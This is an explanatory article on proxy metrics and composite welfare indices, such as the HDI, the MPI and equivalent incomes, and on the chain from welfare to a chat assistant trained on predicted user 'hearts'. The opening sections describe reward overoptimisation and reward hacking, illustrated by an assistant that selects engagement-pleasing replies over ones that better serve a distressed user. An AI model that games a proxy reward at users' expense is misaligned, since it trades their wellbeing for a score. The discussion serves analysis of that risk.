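# Proxy metrics, composite welfare indices and rewards learned from a single social metric

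## From welfare to a trained system: the steps and the terms

Welfare is how well people's lives go. No instrument measures it directly, so governments and researchers use indicators, which are single measured quantities such as life expectancy or household income. They often rescale, weight and combine several indicators into a single number, called a composite index. Because a good index takes time and money to produce, people tend to watch one number that is quicker and cheaper to get when they make everyday decisions. This number is called a proxy metric.

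Developers of AI systems have gone a step further by training a model to predict the metric and then training a second system to raise that prediction. Whether the second system still improves welfare depends on every substitution between welfare and the prediction. Five symbols distinguish the steps: W for welfare, I for the index, M for the metric, r̂ (read "r-hat") for the learned reward, and π for the policy, the rule the trained system uses to choose what to do.

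### A chat service, step by step

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant and wants its users' lives to go well, which is W. To estimate W, it could survey a sample of users every three months about sleep, loneliness, money worries and satisfaction with life, and combine each person's answers into a single score, I. But surveys cost money, many people ignore them, and the answers come months after the conversations that might have affected them.

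Users of the app can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and the company can count the hearts by the end of the day. M is the share of replies that get a heart.

The survey here is made up, but Meta did use hearts to train its chatbot, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They say that hearts are a practical proxy and that they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself. Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of replies, and training generates a great many replies that no user reads. The company therefore makes the next substitution, using predicted hearts in place of actual ones. It trains r̂ to estimate, from the conversation so far and a candidate reply, how likely a user would be to add a heart. Finally, it trains the assistant, π, to write replies for which r̂ is high.

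The whole chain is W → I → M → r̂ → π. Each step had a sensible reason. The company used the index I because welfare can't be measured directly, the metric M because the survey is slow, and the learned reward r̂ because hearts are rare. But although the company set out to improve lives, it now trains its assistant on a prediction of whether users will press the heart button.

### What a reward model is

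A reward model is a model trained to score outcomes or responses. For chat assistants, it usually starts as a language model. Engineers replace the part that picks the next word with one that outputs a single number.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) sets out the standard recipe in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Usually, an annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training pushes the reward model's score for the chosen reply above its score for the other. Meta's heart model instead learned from single replies. Each training example held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 if the user had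 added a heart or 0 if not, and the model learned to output the probability that the user would add one.

Once trained, such a model maps text to a number. The heart data had no labels for the user's sleep or loneliness, so the number can reflect those things only as far as hearts correlate with them. Lambert calls the reward signal in this kind of training "at best a proxy objective", and that applies even to the standard version with paid annotators.

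### Raising the score: best-of-N and reinforcement learning

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible replies to any given prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is its policy before optimisation starts.

Best-of-N selection is the simplest way to use r̂. The system draws N replies from the reference policy, scores them with r̂, and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't require any change to the assistant. Developers can also train the assistant on the selected replies and repeat the process, which is roughly what Meta did, with N = 4.

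Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The assistant writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. Each round starts where the previous one ended, so small changes accumulate, and after thousands of rounds the assistant may write replies that the reference policy would almost never have written. A single round of best-of-N can't go that far, because a reply must be among the N draws to be chosen. Selection can therefore make a reply at most N times as likely as it was.

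It helps to have a number for how far the policy has moved, and the usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y runs over the possible replies. The KL divergence is the average, over replies drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply is now than before. Suppose the old assistant ended one conversation in ten with a warm goodbye and the other nine with a question. If the new one does each half the time, the KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 5 + 0.5 · ln(5/9), or about 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the new assistant says goodbye nine times in ten, the divergence is about 1.76. For two identical policies it is zero. Swapping the two policies generally changes the answer, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though people in the field call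 it one. In the order written here, it is large when the new policy often does things that the old one rarely did.

For best-of-N, the exact formula is KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses to place its results on a common axis. To derive it, let u be the rank of a reply by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes that reply N · u^(N−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning replies gives the formula. The KL is 0.64 nats at N = 4, 5.9 at N = 1,000, and 10.0 at N = 60,000, the largest N in the paper. Because KL grows roughly with log N, selection takes a lot of compute to move replies far from the original distribution.

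Developers also use KL divergence as a leash. Instead of maximising r̂ alone they maximise

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E stands for the average over prompts and replies, and β sets the price of moving away. The leash limits how far the policy goes and has nothing to do with where it goes: a helpful change costs as much as a harmful one of the same size.

Optimisation pressure means how far a policy has moved from the reference policy to raise its score, and KL divergence is only a rough gauge of it. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare training methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning reached its gains, and then overshot them, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N did. A policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal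 and barely increase it.

### Where errors enter

Suppose a user writes at midnight that she has quarrelled with her sister and can't sleep. The assistant has three candidate replies. The figures below are invented and put I, M and r̂ on a common scale, where 0 is an average reply. The index column shows how much each reply would change her later survey score.

| Reply | Index I | Expected metric M | Learned reward r̂ |
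|---|---|---|---|
| A warm goodnight with kind wishes | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| A question about the quarrel, and a suggestion to ring the sister tomorrow | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A list of tips for falling asleep | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The metric-index gap is the metric's value minus the index's value for the same outcome. For the warm goodnight it is 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4, and for the question it is −0.6. Estimation error is the learned reward minus the metric's expected value, which the reward model was trained to predict. For the goodnight it is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. Best-of-3 picks the goodnight, which has the lowest index value of the three candidates.

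A better reward model would not have helped here. Even with zero estimation error, the r̂ column would match the M column, and the goodnight would still score highest.

The two errors are parts of one sum, which also has a third part:

r̂ − W = (r̂ − M) + (M − I) + (I − W)

with M, I and W standing for expected values. The last bracket is the mismatch between the index and welfare itself, and it is the hardest to deal with, because nobody has a column of figures for W. The survey may leave out something that matters to people, or weight it badly. The step from r̂ to π can go wrong too, since training may fail to raise r̂, or may raise it only on the kinds of prompt used in training. (Oddly enough, that failure can be a mercy. If r̂ is bad, users may be better off with an assistant that is poor at maximising it.)

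*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines all the bracketed terms into one "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward. This describes the total shortfall, but the separate terms are more useful for deciding what to do about it, because their remedies differ. More data on hearts, or a larger reward model, should shrink the estimation error. Neither would reduce the metric-index gap, because neither would show whether hearts correlate with better sleep.

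The size of an error is also a poor guide to how much it matters. If the gap were the same for every reply, the ranking would not change and best-of-N would still choose correctly. Meta's training data give an example of a large and mostly harmless distortion. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with hearts from about 0.1% in live traffic to 10% in the training set, to give the model enough positive cases to learn from. Read as a probability, the model's output for a typical reply should therefore be about a hundred times too high. But this inflation does not change the order of the replies, and selection uses only the order. The damage comes from error that varies from one reply to the next, especially error that is largest for the highest-scoring replies, because optimisation selects those.

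One practical difficulty is that I and M are measured over different units. A heart applies to one reply, while a survey score covers a person's last three months, so nobody can observe the index column of the table for a single message. The company can still compare the two for whole policies by randomly assigning users to the old assistant or the new one, waiting, and then measuring both hearts and survey scores in each group.

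### Goodhart's law, and three questions

Goodhart's law is the proposition that a statistical regularity tends to break down once it is used for control. In the early 1970s, central banks began using measures of the money supply to guide their efforts to control inflation. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the measure that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed, and the failures seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to Goodhart's paper on the British experience, in the volumes from its Sydney conference that July. He meant it as a throwaway line. The version most people now quote is Marilyn Strathern's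 from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law applies to real correlations, not just coincidences. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales predict weddings and, to some extent, births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. The correlation held under arrangements that the policy itself changed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies the different ways this can happen.

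Arguments about proxy metrics often run together three questions that need different evidence.

*Is the metric a good measure now?* Existing data can answer this. Han and colleagues compared hearts with retention, defined as whether a new user was still active in the second week. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, after adjustment for factors such as how many prompts the user had sent. This is evidence that hearts are informative, but it is weaker evidence about welfare, since people also stay with things that are bad for them.

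*Does it stay good when someone optimises it?* A correlation in old data cannot settle this, however strong, because the data come from an assistant that nobody had yet trained to collect hearts. The bad outcome is called overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains in the proxy come with losses in the thing it stands for. People most easily mistake an answer to the previous question for an answer to this one, as the central banks of the 1970s did when they chose targets for their good track record.

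A rising count of hearts can't show whether users are better off, because training on hearts can raise the count either way. To find out, someone has to keep measuring the welfare index or another quantity that the training doesn't optimize. Gao and colleagues could watch for the turning point because their experiment treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, since collecting enough human labels was too expensive. The chat company has no such substitute for its users' welfare. Its survey reports every three months, while one round of training of the kind that Han and colleagues describe takes a day or two, so many rounds could pass between surveys.

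## How a composite welfare index is built

Anyone building a composite welfare index has to decide what belongs to a good life, how to put measures in different units, such as years and dollars, on one scale, and how much of one makes up for a shortage of another. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

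The handbook has ten steps. The builders develop a theoretical framework, select variables, fill in missing data and examine how the variables move together. Then they rescale the variables, weight and combine them, and check how much the result depends on those choices. In the last three steps, they break down the finished index to see what drives it, compare it with other variables, and present it.

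The best-known composite welfare index is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for 193 countries.

### Before any arithmetic

The HDI defines human development as a long and healthy life, access to knowledge, and a decent standard of living, and everything else has a weight of zero. These exclusions can substantially affect the gaps between countries' scores. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories, on which countries with low HDIs average 0.62 and those with very high HDIs average 0.61. If UNDP made nature a fourth component of the HDI, the gap between the two groups would shrink.

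The next step is to choose indicators. For knowledge, the HDI uses the average years of schooling adults have had and the years children can expect. Ten years of schooling raise both figures even if the child learns little. *Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, instead uses the share of children and young people who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics. This is closer to what most people mean by education, but measuring it requires tests.

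Some data are always missing. The OECD handbook lists remedies ranging from filling gaps with an average to multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times so that the spread of the estimates shows the uncertainty. When the World Bank has no usable income figure for a country, UNDP's staff convert the country's national income into international dollars for a base year and extend the series with its growth rates. Old values also change as better data arrive. The 2025 report gave India an HDI of 0.685 for 2023, and the 2026 report revised it to 0.692, according to Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026). The revision is seven times as large as India's measured gain in 2025.

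How much the indicators should correlate depends on how they relate to what the index measures. Three thermometers in one room should agree because they all respond to the same temperature, and if one disagrees, it is probably broken. Income, health and schooling together make up human development, so a country can do well on one and badly on another without any of the measurements being wrong. Statisticians call the thermometer case a reflective model and the human development case a formative one. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a welfare index has to be formative, so weak correlation is no reason to drop a component.

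### Rescaling and averaging

Years and dollars need a common scale before anyone can average them. The usual method is min-max rescaling:

x′ = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The builder chooses the minimum and maximum, often called goalposts. A country scores 0 at the lower goalpost and 1 at the upper.

There are two common ways to combine the rescaled scores x₁, …, xₙ, using weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to 1:

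Arithmetic mean: A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Geometric mean: G = x₁^w₁ · x₂^w₂ · … · xₙ^wₙ

Under an arithmetic mean with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in the income score offsets a loss of 0.1 in the health score, however poor health already is. Under a geometric mean with equal weights, if the health score halves, the income score has to double to keep the index unchanged. A loss of 0.1 in health therefore requires a larger percentage gain in income where health is already poor.

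The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to the family M_p = (Σ wᵢxᵢ^p)^(1/p), where xᵢ is the score on component i and wᵢ is its weight. The arithmetic mean is the case p = 1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, and in that limit higher scores on other components cannot make up for the worst one.

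To see how much this matters, da Silva Vieira and colleagues invented ten countries with scores on five components. Four of them appear below, with means calculated from their scores. A high environmental score means low emissions and material use.

| Country | CO₂ | Materials | Life expectancy | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
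| A | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| J | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

Country C is well off but heavily polluted, and J is poor with middling scores. The arithmetic mean puts C ahead, and the geometric mean puts J far ahead. A weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole index zero, so while C's environmental scores are zero, no change in its health or schooling can move its index. Builders who use this mean therefore have to set the lower goalpost below anything a country is likely to record.

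### India's Human Development Index, worked out

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) list the goalposts, which are the minimum and maximum values used for each indicator. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, expected schooling from 0 to 18 years, and mean schooling among adults from 0 to 15 years. National income per head runs from $100 to $75,000, in 2021 dollars adjusted for differences in local prices. According to Outlook India, the 2026 report lists India's life expectancy as 72.5 years, expected schooling as 13 years, mean schooling as 7.3 years, and income per head as $10,332.

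- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Expected schooling: 13 / 18 = 0.722
- Mean schooling: 7.3 / 15 = 0.487
- Education, the arithmetic mean of the two: 0.604
- Income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

The published value is 0.700. Rounding in the inputs can account for the difference, which suggests that UNDP kept the same goalposts from one year to the next. Even a small difference matters here because UNDP's "high human development" category begins at 0.700, and India has just entered it for the first time.

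UNDP uses an arithmetic mean within the education dimension of the Human Development Index. Its reasoning is that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are keen to get every child into school, so progress with children should fully offset the shortfall among adults. UNDP combines the index's three dimensions with a geometric mean. An arithmetic mean of the three would have given India a score of 0.704.

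Because the income score uses a logarithm, equal percentage rises in income add equal amounts to it. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds about 0.105, and so does going from $30,000 to $60,000. UNDP uses the logarithm because it holds that each extra dollar does less to expand people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score, and nine countries were above that level in 2023.

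Goalposts are chosen rather than measured. UNDP defends the life-expectancy floor of 20 years by noting that no country fell below it in the twentieth century, and calls the ceiling of 85 an aspirational target, although Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have already exceeded it. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* used a floor of 25 years and an income range of $200 to $40,000. In a geometric mean, moving a ceiling has little effect on the ranking. If UNDP raised the life-expectancy ceiling to 90, every country's HDI would fall by the same 2.4% and the ranking would not change, apart from places already at the cap, though India would drop to 0.683 and out of its new category. Moving a floor alters the ranking because it changes the scores of countries close to the floor by a larger proportion.

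### Averages and overlaps

All the inputs are national averages, so the HDI is the same whether a country's schooling is spread evenly or half the adults have none. UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted version, which marks down each dimension by its Atkinson index. This index is one minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean of people's outcomes. For two people with incomes of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the arithmetic mean is 5, so the markdown is 20%. Marking down all three dimensions lowers India's HDI by 30%, to 0.490.

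Even that version treats each dimension separately, so a country where the same people are sick, unschooled and poor gets the same score as one where these problems fall on different people. UNDP names this as its main disadvantage. Measuring the overlap requires data on all the dimensions for each person, collected in a single survey.

The Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) starts from such surveys. It uses a counting method that Sabina Alkire and James Foster described in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011). An analyst goes through ten indicators for each household and marks whether it is deprived in each. Health and education have two indicators apiece, each with a weight of 1/6. Living standards have six (cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets), each with a weight of 1/18. Adding the weights of a household's deprivations gives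 its score, and everyone in a household that scores 1/3 or more counts as poor. The index is then

MPI = H × A

where H is the share of people who are poor and A is the average score among them. In a village of 1,000 people with 200 poor and an average score of 0.45, the MPI is 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.09. If a poor family loses its electricity, A rises and so does the index, whereas a plain headcount would not move.

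A household's assets can't offset a malnourished child under this method, but the cutoff can separate households with similar scores. A household with a malnourished member, no electricity, a dirt floor and a dung-fired stove scores exactly 1/3, the cutoff, and counts as poor. Another household has adequate food and schooling but lacks clean fuel, sanitation, safe water, electricity and decent housing. It scores 5/18 and does not count as poor, so its deprivations are left out of the index. These classifications depend on the weights and cutoff that the index's designers chose.

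The two approaches can move in opposite directions. In 2025 the global HDI rose by 0.001, the smallest gain on record outside the pandemic years, while the number of people in multidimensional poverty rose for the first time since measurement began in 2010, as Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) relates from the same UNDP report. (A number of people can rise through population growth alone, so the two facts don't conflict.)

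### The price of a year of life

UNDP gives its three dimensions equal weights, which sounds like a refusal to take sides. But any formula that combines income and life expectancy implies a rate of exchange between them, and for the HDI a little calculus is enough to find it. Write L for life expectancy and Y for income per head. With education held fixed, a small change in the two alters the logarithm of the HDI by

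⅓ · [ dL / (L − 20) + dY / (Y · ln(Y/100)) ]

Setting this to zero gives the loss of income that exactly cancels one more year of life expectancy:

price of a year = Y · ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

UNDP's technical notes work through the figures for Benin in 2023, when income was $3,806 a head and life expectancy was 60.8 years. At those levels, an extra year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as about $340 of extra annual income per head. The equivalent is about $910 in India in 2025 and about $6,200 in a hypothetical rich country with an income of $60,000 a head and a life expectancy of 82. So a policy that lengthened lives by a year but cut annual income by $400 a head would lower Benin's HDI and raise the rich country's.

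Martin Ravallion, a longtime World Bank economist, made this calculation in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), soon after UNDP had switched to the geometric mean. He found that the index valued an extra year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's recorded income was then $176 a head, barely above the index's income floor of $163. A geometric mean rises sharply when a component near zero increases, so a tiny gain in income raised Zimbabwe's score as much as an extra year of life. Ravallion also thought the formula valued schooling too highly, and the same complaint applies to today's version. In India, it values an extra year of mean schooling at about $2,640 a head, which is nearly three times the value of an extra year of life and about a quarter of average income.

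Most of the variation in the price of a year of life disappears when it is divided by income. The price is about 9% of income in Benin and India and about 10% in the imaginary rich country. A defender of the HDI can add that income enters the index only as a stand-in for capabilities, and that a dollar expands these far more in Benin. In index units, the trade-off is close to one for one everywhere, with a point of health worth 0.88 points of income in Benin and 1.01 in the rich country. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the HDI undervalues African lives. But it doesn't justify the near-zero prices close to the income floor, which result from where the floor is set. It also shifts the disagreement to the use of a logarithm for income, which is itself a judgement about how fast extra money loses its value.

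The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls equal weighting transparent and easy to communicate "but essentially arbitrary", since no theory or evidence supports treating a rescaled unit of health as equal to one of education.

### Weights on paper and in effect

Even the stated weights may be misleading. Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli examined six indices, including the HDI and two university league tables, in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013). For each component they measured how much of the variation in the index would disappear, on average, if one held that component fixed:

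Sᵢ = Var( E[ I | xᵢ ] ) / Var( I )

A component's measured influence on an index was often very different from its nominal weight, because components are correlated and some vary more than others. A component that rises and falls with the others also reflects their influence, and one that hardly varies between countries has almost no effect on the ranking, whatever its weight. In some of the indices studied, no set of non-negative weights could have given the components the importance the developers had announced.

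The table below shows the effect for the ten invented countries. Each component has a weight of 20% in an arithmetic mean. The last column gives each component's squared correlation with the finished index. This is a simpler version of Sᵢ that captures only linear relationships.

| Component | Nominal weight | Correlation with the index | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ emissions | 20% | 0.35 | 0.12 |
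| Material use | 20% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Life expectancy | 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Education | 20% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Income | 20% | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Education and life expectancy rise together across these countries, so they largely determine which countries rank highest. The squared values add up to more than 1 because the components overlap. Although the weights are equal, the environment affects the ranking less than schooling does.

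The weights in an arithmetic mean can also be understood as rates of exchange between components. If the CO₂ and education scores have equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in one is worth the same as a gain of 0.1 in the other, whatever the other countries' scores. Someone using the index to choose a policy needs these rates, while someone reading a league table needs to know what drives the differences between countries. Developers tend to publish one set of weights and let readers assume it provides both.

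### Asking people for the weights

If weights are value judgements, perhaps they should come from the people whose welfare is at stake. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Nichole Szembrot tried this in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014). They compiled a long list of aspects of well-being from the work of economists, psychologists and philosophers, then asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical situations, such as one with somewhat better health and another with somewhat more freedom. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much a small improvement in each aspect was worth relative to the others. Aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom received high weights, as did happiness and life satisfaction.

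Unlike equal weights, these weights describe trade-offs that people say they would make. They also have the weaknesses of surveys. Respondents don't have to live with their hypothetical choices, the wording of an aspect can raise or lower its weight, and Americans in an online survey don't represent people in Benin. Averaging the answers also hides disagreement. If half the population cares mostly about family and the other half mostly about freedom, the average weights may not match anyone's priorities.

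An easier way to set the weights is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and estimate how strongly each condition is associated with higher answers. The estimated coefficients become the weights. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that these coefficients measure association rather than what ought to matter, and that the method reduces welfare to a feeling. These objections seem right, but the method does capture diminishing returns without anyone having to assume a logarithm.

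Marc Fleurbaey, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, and various co-authors have developed an approach that allows for differences between people. It converts each person's situation into a sum of money. Take a woman who earns $20,000 a year and has chronic back pain. If she would be equally content with $15,000 and no pain, her equivalent income is $15,000. A man with the same pay and pain who would give up only $2,000 to be rid of it has an equivalent income of $18,000. In general, the method fixes reference levels q* for everything other than income, then finds the income y* at which the person is indifferent between (y*, q*) and their actual situation (y, q). Fleurbaey and Guillaume Gaulier compared OECD countries in this way in *International Comparisons of Living Standards by Equivalent Incomes* (2009).

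The method's main attraction is that it doesn't impose a common weight on health. Someone still has to choose the reference levels, though, and the choice can alter who counts as worse off. If the reference is full health, the method compares two healthy people by income alone. With any other reference, the comparison also depends on their preferences about health. The method doesn't fully solve Ravallion's problem either. Poor people can't pay much for a longer life, so a price based on their own preferences will still be low in dollars, although it now has a reason behind it that people can examine and dispute.

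### Thirty-one indicators and no index

In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, the UN's member states asked for a limited set of indicators to "complement and go beyond" gross domestic product. The Secretary-General appointed an expert group in May 2025 to recommend them. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig chaired the group, which also included Joseph Stiglitz. It published *Counting What Counts* in May 2026.

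The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators that are not combined into a total. Five indicators, including deaths in conflict, violence by intimate partners and greenhouse gas emissions, cover what the group calls foundational principles. Fourteen describe current well-being, from disposable income and healthy life expectancy to homicide, life satisfaction and loneliness. Six, including the MPI, deal with equity, and six with the resources that future generations will inherit. Almost half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which is why many countries already collect them.

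The group wanted a composite index, or a small number of them, but its members could not agree on which. According to the report, a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off when one indicator improves and another gets worse. GDP's narrowness is part of its appeal because a single figure is easy to communicate, and people the group consulted warned that a complicated alternative might leave GDP in place as the default. But there is no universally agreed method for choosing the weights that any composite index requires, and different assumptions can give markedly different results.

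Two options got as far as a sketch. The simpler one adjusts household income for inequality. The analyst fixes a reference level of inequality, the global median in some base year, and marks a country's income up if it is more equal than that and down if it is less. Using the Gini index, a measure that runs from 0 for complete equality to 1, one could multiply income by (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini). An average income of $20,000 with a Gini of 0.45 and a reference of 0.38 would then become about $17,700. (This formula is only one possibility: the group left the choice of inequality measure open.)

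The broader option, which draws on work by Benoît Decerf, Fleurbaey, Carol Graham and Lustig, starts from that adjusted income and reduces it further wherever health, the environment or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. This approach is related to equivalent income, and the size of each reduction is meant to reflect people's preferences. Published estimates exist for life expectancy, but nobody has yet worked out the weights for other dimensions.

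A health minister learns more from a dashboard that shows healthy life expectancy and the share of low-birthweight babies than from a change in the third decimal of an index. Keeping the indicators separate also stops an economic boom from hiding a rise in loneliness. But a dashboard still involves value judgements. Choosing 31 indicators gives every other one a weight of zero, and a government with a fixed budget still has to trade loneliness against clean water when it spends the money, using weights that nobody has written down. Anything that has to rank options by a single score, as a training algorithm does, needs those weights before it can rank them.

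GDP comes out every quarter, but the group reports average lags of two to four years for several of its indicators, so someone who wants to know how the country is doing this year will use another measure.

### The search for a defensible composite

Two months after the expert group's report, da Silva Vieira and colleagues took up the problem it had left open. Their review, co-authored by Enrico Giovannini, a member of the expert group, sets out nine conditions that a defensible composite would need to meet. Some concern trade-offs: gains in one dimension should never fully make up for failure in another, and uneven performance should lower the score. Others set hard upper limits on environmental damage and hard minimums for basic needs. Among the rest are requirements that the index be sensitive to inequality, harm done to other countries, and the welfare of future generations.

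They then ran 13 methods on the ten invented countries, in effect a large version of the handbook's robustness check. Methods that average the components gave similar rankings, with rank correlations as high as 0.98. Countries with balanced scores kept roughly the same place throughout. Methods that compare countries pair by pair, and can include a veto for unacceptable performance, agreed only moderately with the plain average, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.60.

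Principal component analysis gave the oddest result. It derives weights from the data by finding the combination of indicators that varies most between countries. Rich countries in the data tend to have worse environmental scores, so the method gave the environment negative weights and ranked the heavily polluted country C first out of ten. Deriving weights from the data is still a choice, and it was a very bad one here because it made countries rank higher for having a worse environment.

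Another method, data envelopment analysis, scores each country using the weights that favor it most. Without restrictions, a heavy polluter could be scored with zero weight on the environment, so the reviewers required at least half the total weight to go to the two environmental components and at least 5% to each component. Country I still came fourth despite zeros for life expectancy, education and income, because it had perfect environmental scores and the restrictions guaranteed only 5% of the weight to each of those other three components.

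None of the 13 methods met all nine conditions, though some of the conditions have nothing to do with how scores are combined. For instance, whether a country's figures include the emissions behind its imports depends on how the data are collected. The reviewers therefore recommend building an index from several parts: curves that flatten where more income stops helping, a penalty for imbalance, and vetoes for inexcusable failures.

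For the penalty they favour devices like the Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto Index, which subtracts from the mean S × (S/M), where S is the standard deviation of the scores and M their mean. On a 0-to-1 scale, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 would stay at 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.4, and would drop to 0.18. The geometric mean would have given 0.3. Which of these is right depends on how bad one thinks imbalance is, and the formula can't answer that. (Matteo Mazziotta, who helped to devise this index, is among the review's authors, as is Mario Biggeri, who helped to devise another that it recommends.)

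The reviewers also acknowledge that, because they built the data to contain extreme trade-offs, their exercise shows how far methods can disagree but gives little evidence of how far they do disagree over real countries. Like the expert group, they do not propose a final index.

### What the index stands for

UNDP's technical notes describe each part of the HDI as "a proxy for capabilities", so UNDP itself regards the index as a stand-in. A metric such as a count of hearts can be checked against an index, but nobody has figures for welfare itself to check the index against. With a formative index there couldn't be any, because choosing the components and weights is part of defining welfare. More data on India therefore won't settle a disagreement about how much income the HDI should treat as equal to a year of life.

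Evidence can still reveal part of the gap between I and W. Tests can show when years of schooling fail to track learning, and household surveys can find groups whose lives are getting worse while the national average hides it. Stated preferences and equivalent incomes can show when an index's weights are far from the trade-offs people would make for themselves. The rest of the gap is disagreement about values, which a builder can state openly but more measurement can't resolve.

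All of this applies to the chat company's quarterly survey. If the company averages its users' answers, each on a scale from 0 to 10, a two-point improvement in sleep cancels a two-point rise in loneliness, though the company may never have meant to weight them equally.

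## When one metric can stand for an index

Even if the chat company settles on weights it can defend, its survey will be slower and more expensive than counting hearts. A single metric can also make experiments smaller. Medical researchers often judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, because waiting for enough deaths to compare survival takes more patients and more years. Using a single metric also avoids arguments about how to weight several.

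These savings are worthwhile only if the metric leads to the same decisions as the index would. The usual check is correlation, and GDP per head, the most widely used single metric, correlates extremely highly with welfare.

### GDP per head and welfare

Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, compared GDP per head with a measure they call consumption-equivalent welfare. They imagine someone who is about to live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing how rich they will be, how hard they will work or how long they will live. Suppose this person could choose between a random life in France and a random life in the United States with consumption cut to a fraction λ of its actual level. The λ that makes the two equally attractive is France's welfare relative to America's. In a simplified version,

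log λ = u · (e − e_US)/e_US + log(c/c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

where e is life expectancy, u the value of a year of life in the country, c average consumption, v(ℓ) the value of leisure, and σ² the variance of log consumption, a measure of inequality. Longer lives and more leisure raise λ, and inequality lowers it.

The full calculation uses household surveys from 13 countries. These are five of them, with the United States set to 100:

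| Country | GDP per head | Welfare | Life expectancy | Hours worked per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 77.4 | 877 |
| France | 67.2 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 535 |
| Russia | 37.0 | 20.7 | 67.1 | 753 |
| Mexico | 28.6 | 21.9 | 74.2 | 906 |
| South Africa (1993) | 16.0 | 7.4 | 60.9 | 650 |

Across 13 countries, the logarithms of GDP per head and welfare have a correlation of 0.98, but the median gap between the two measures is about 35%. With cruder data for 152 countries, the correlation is 0.96 and the average gap is about 27%.

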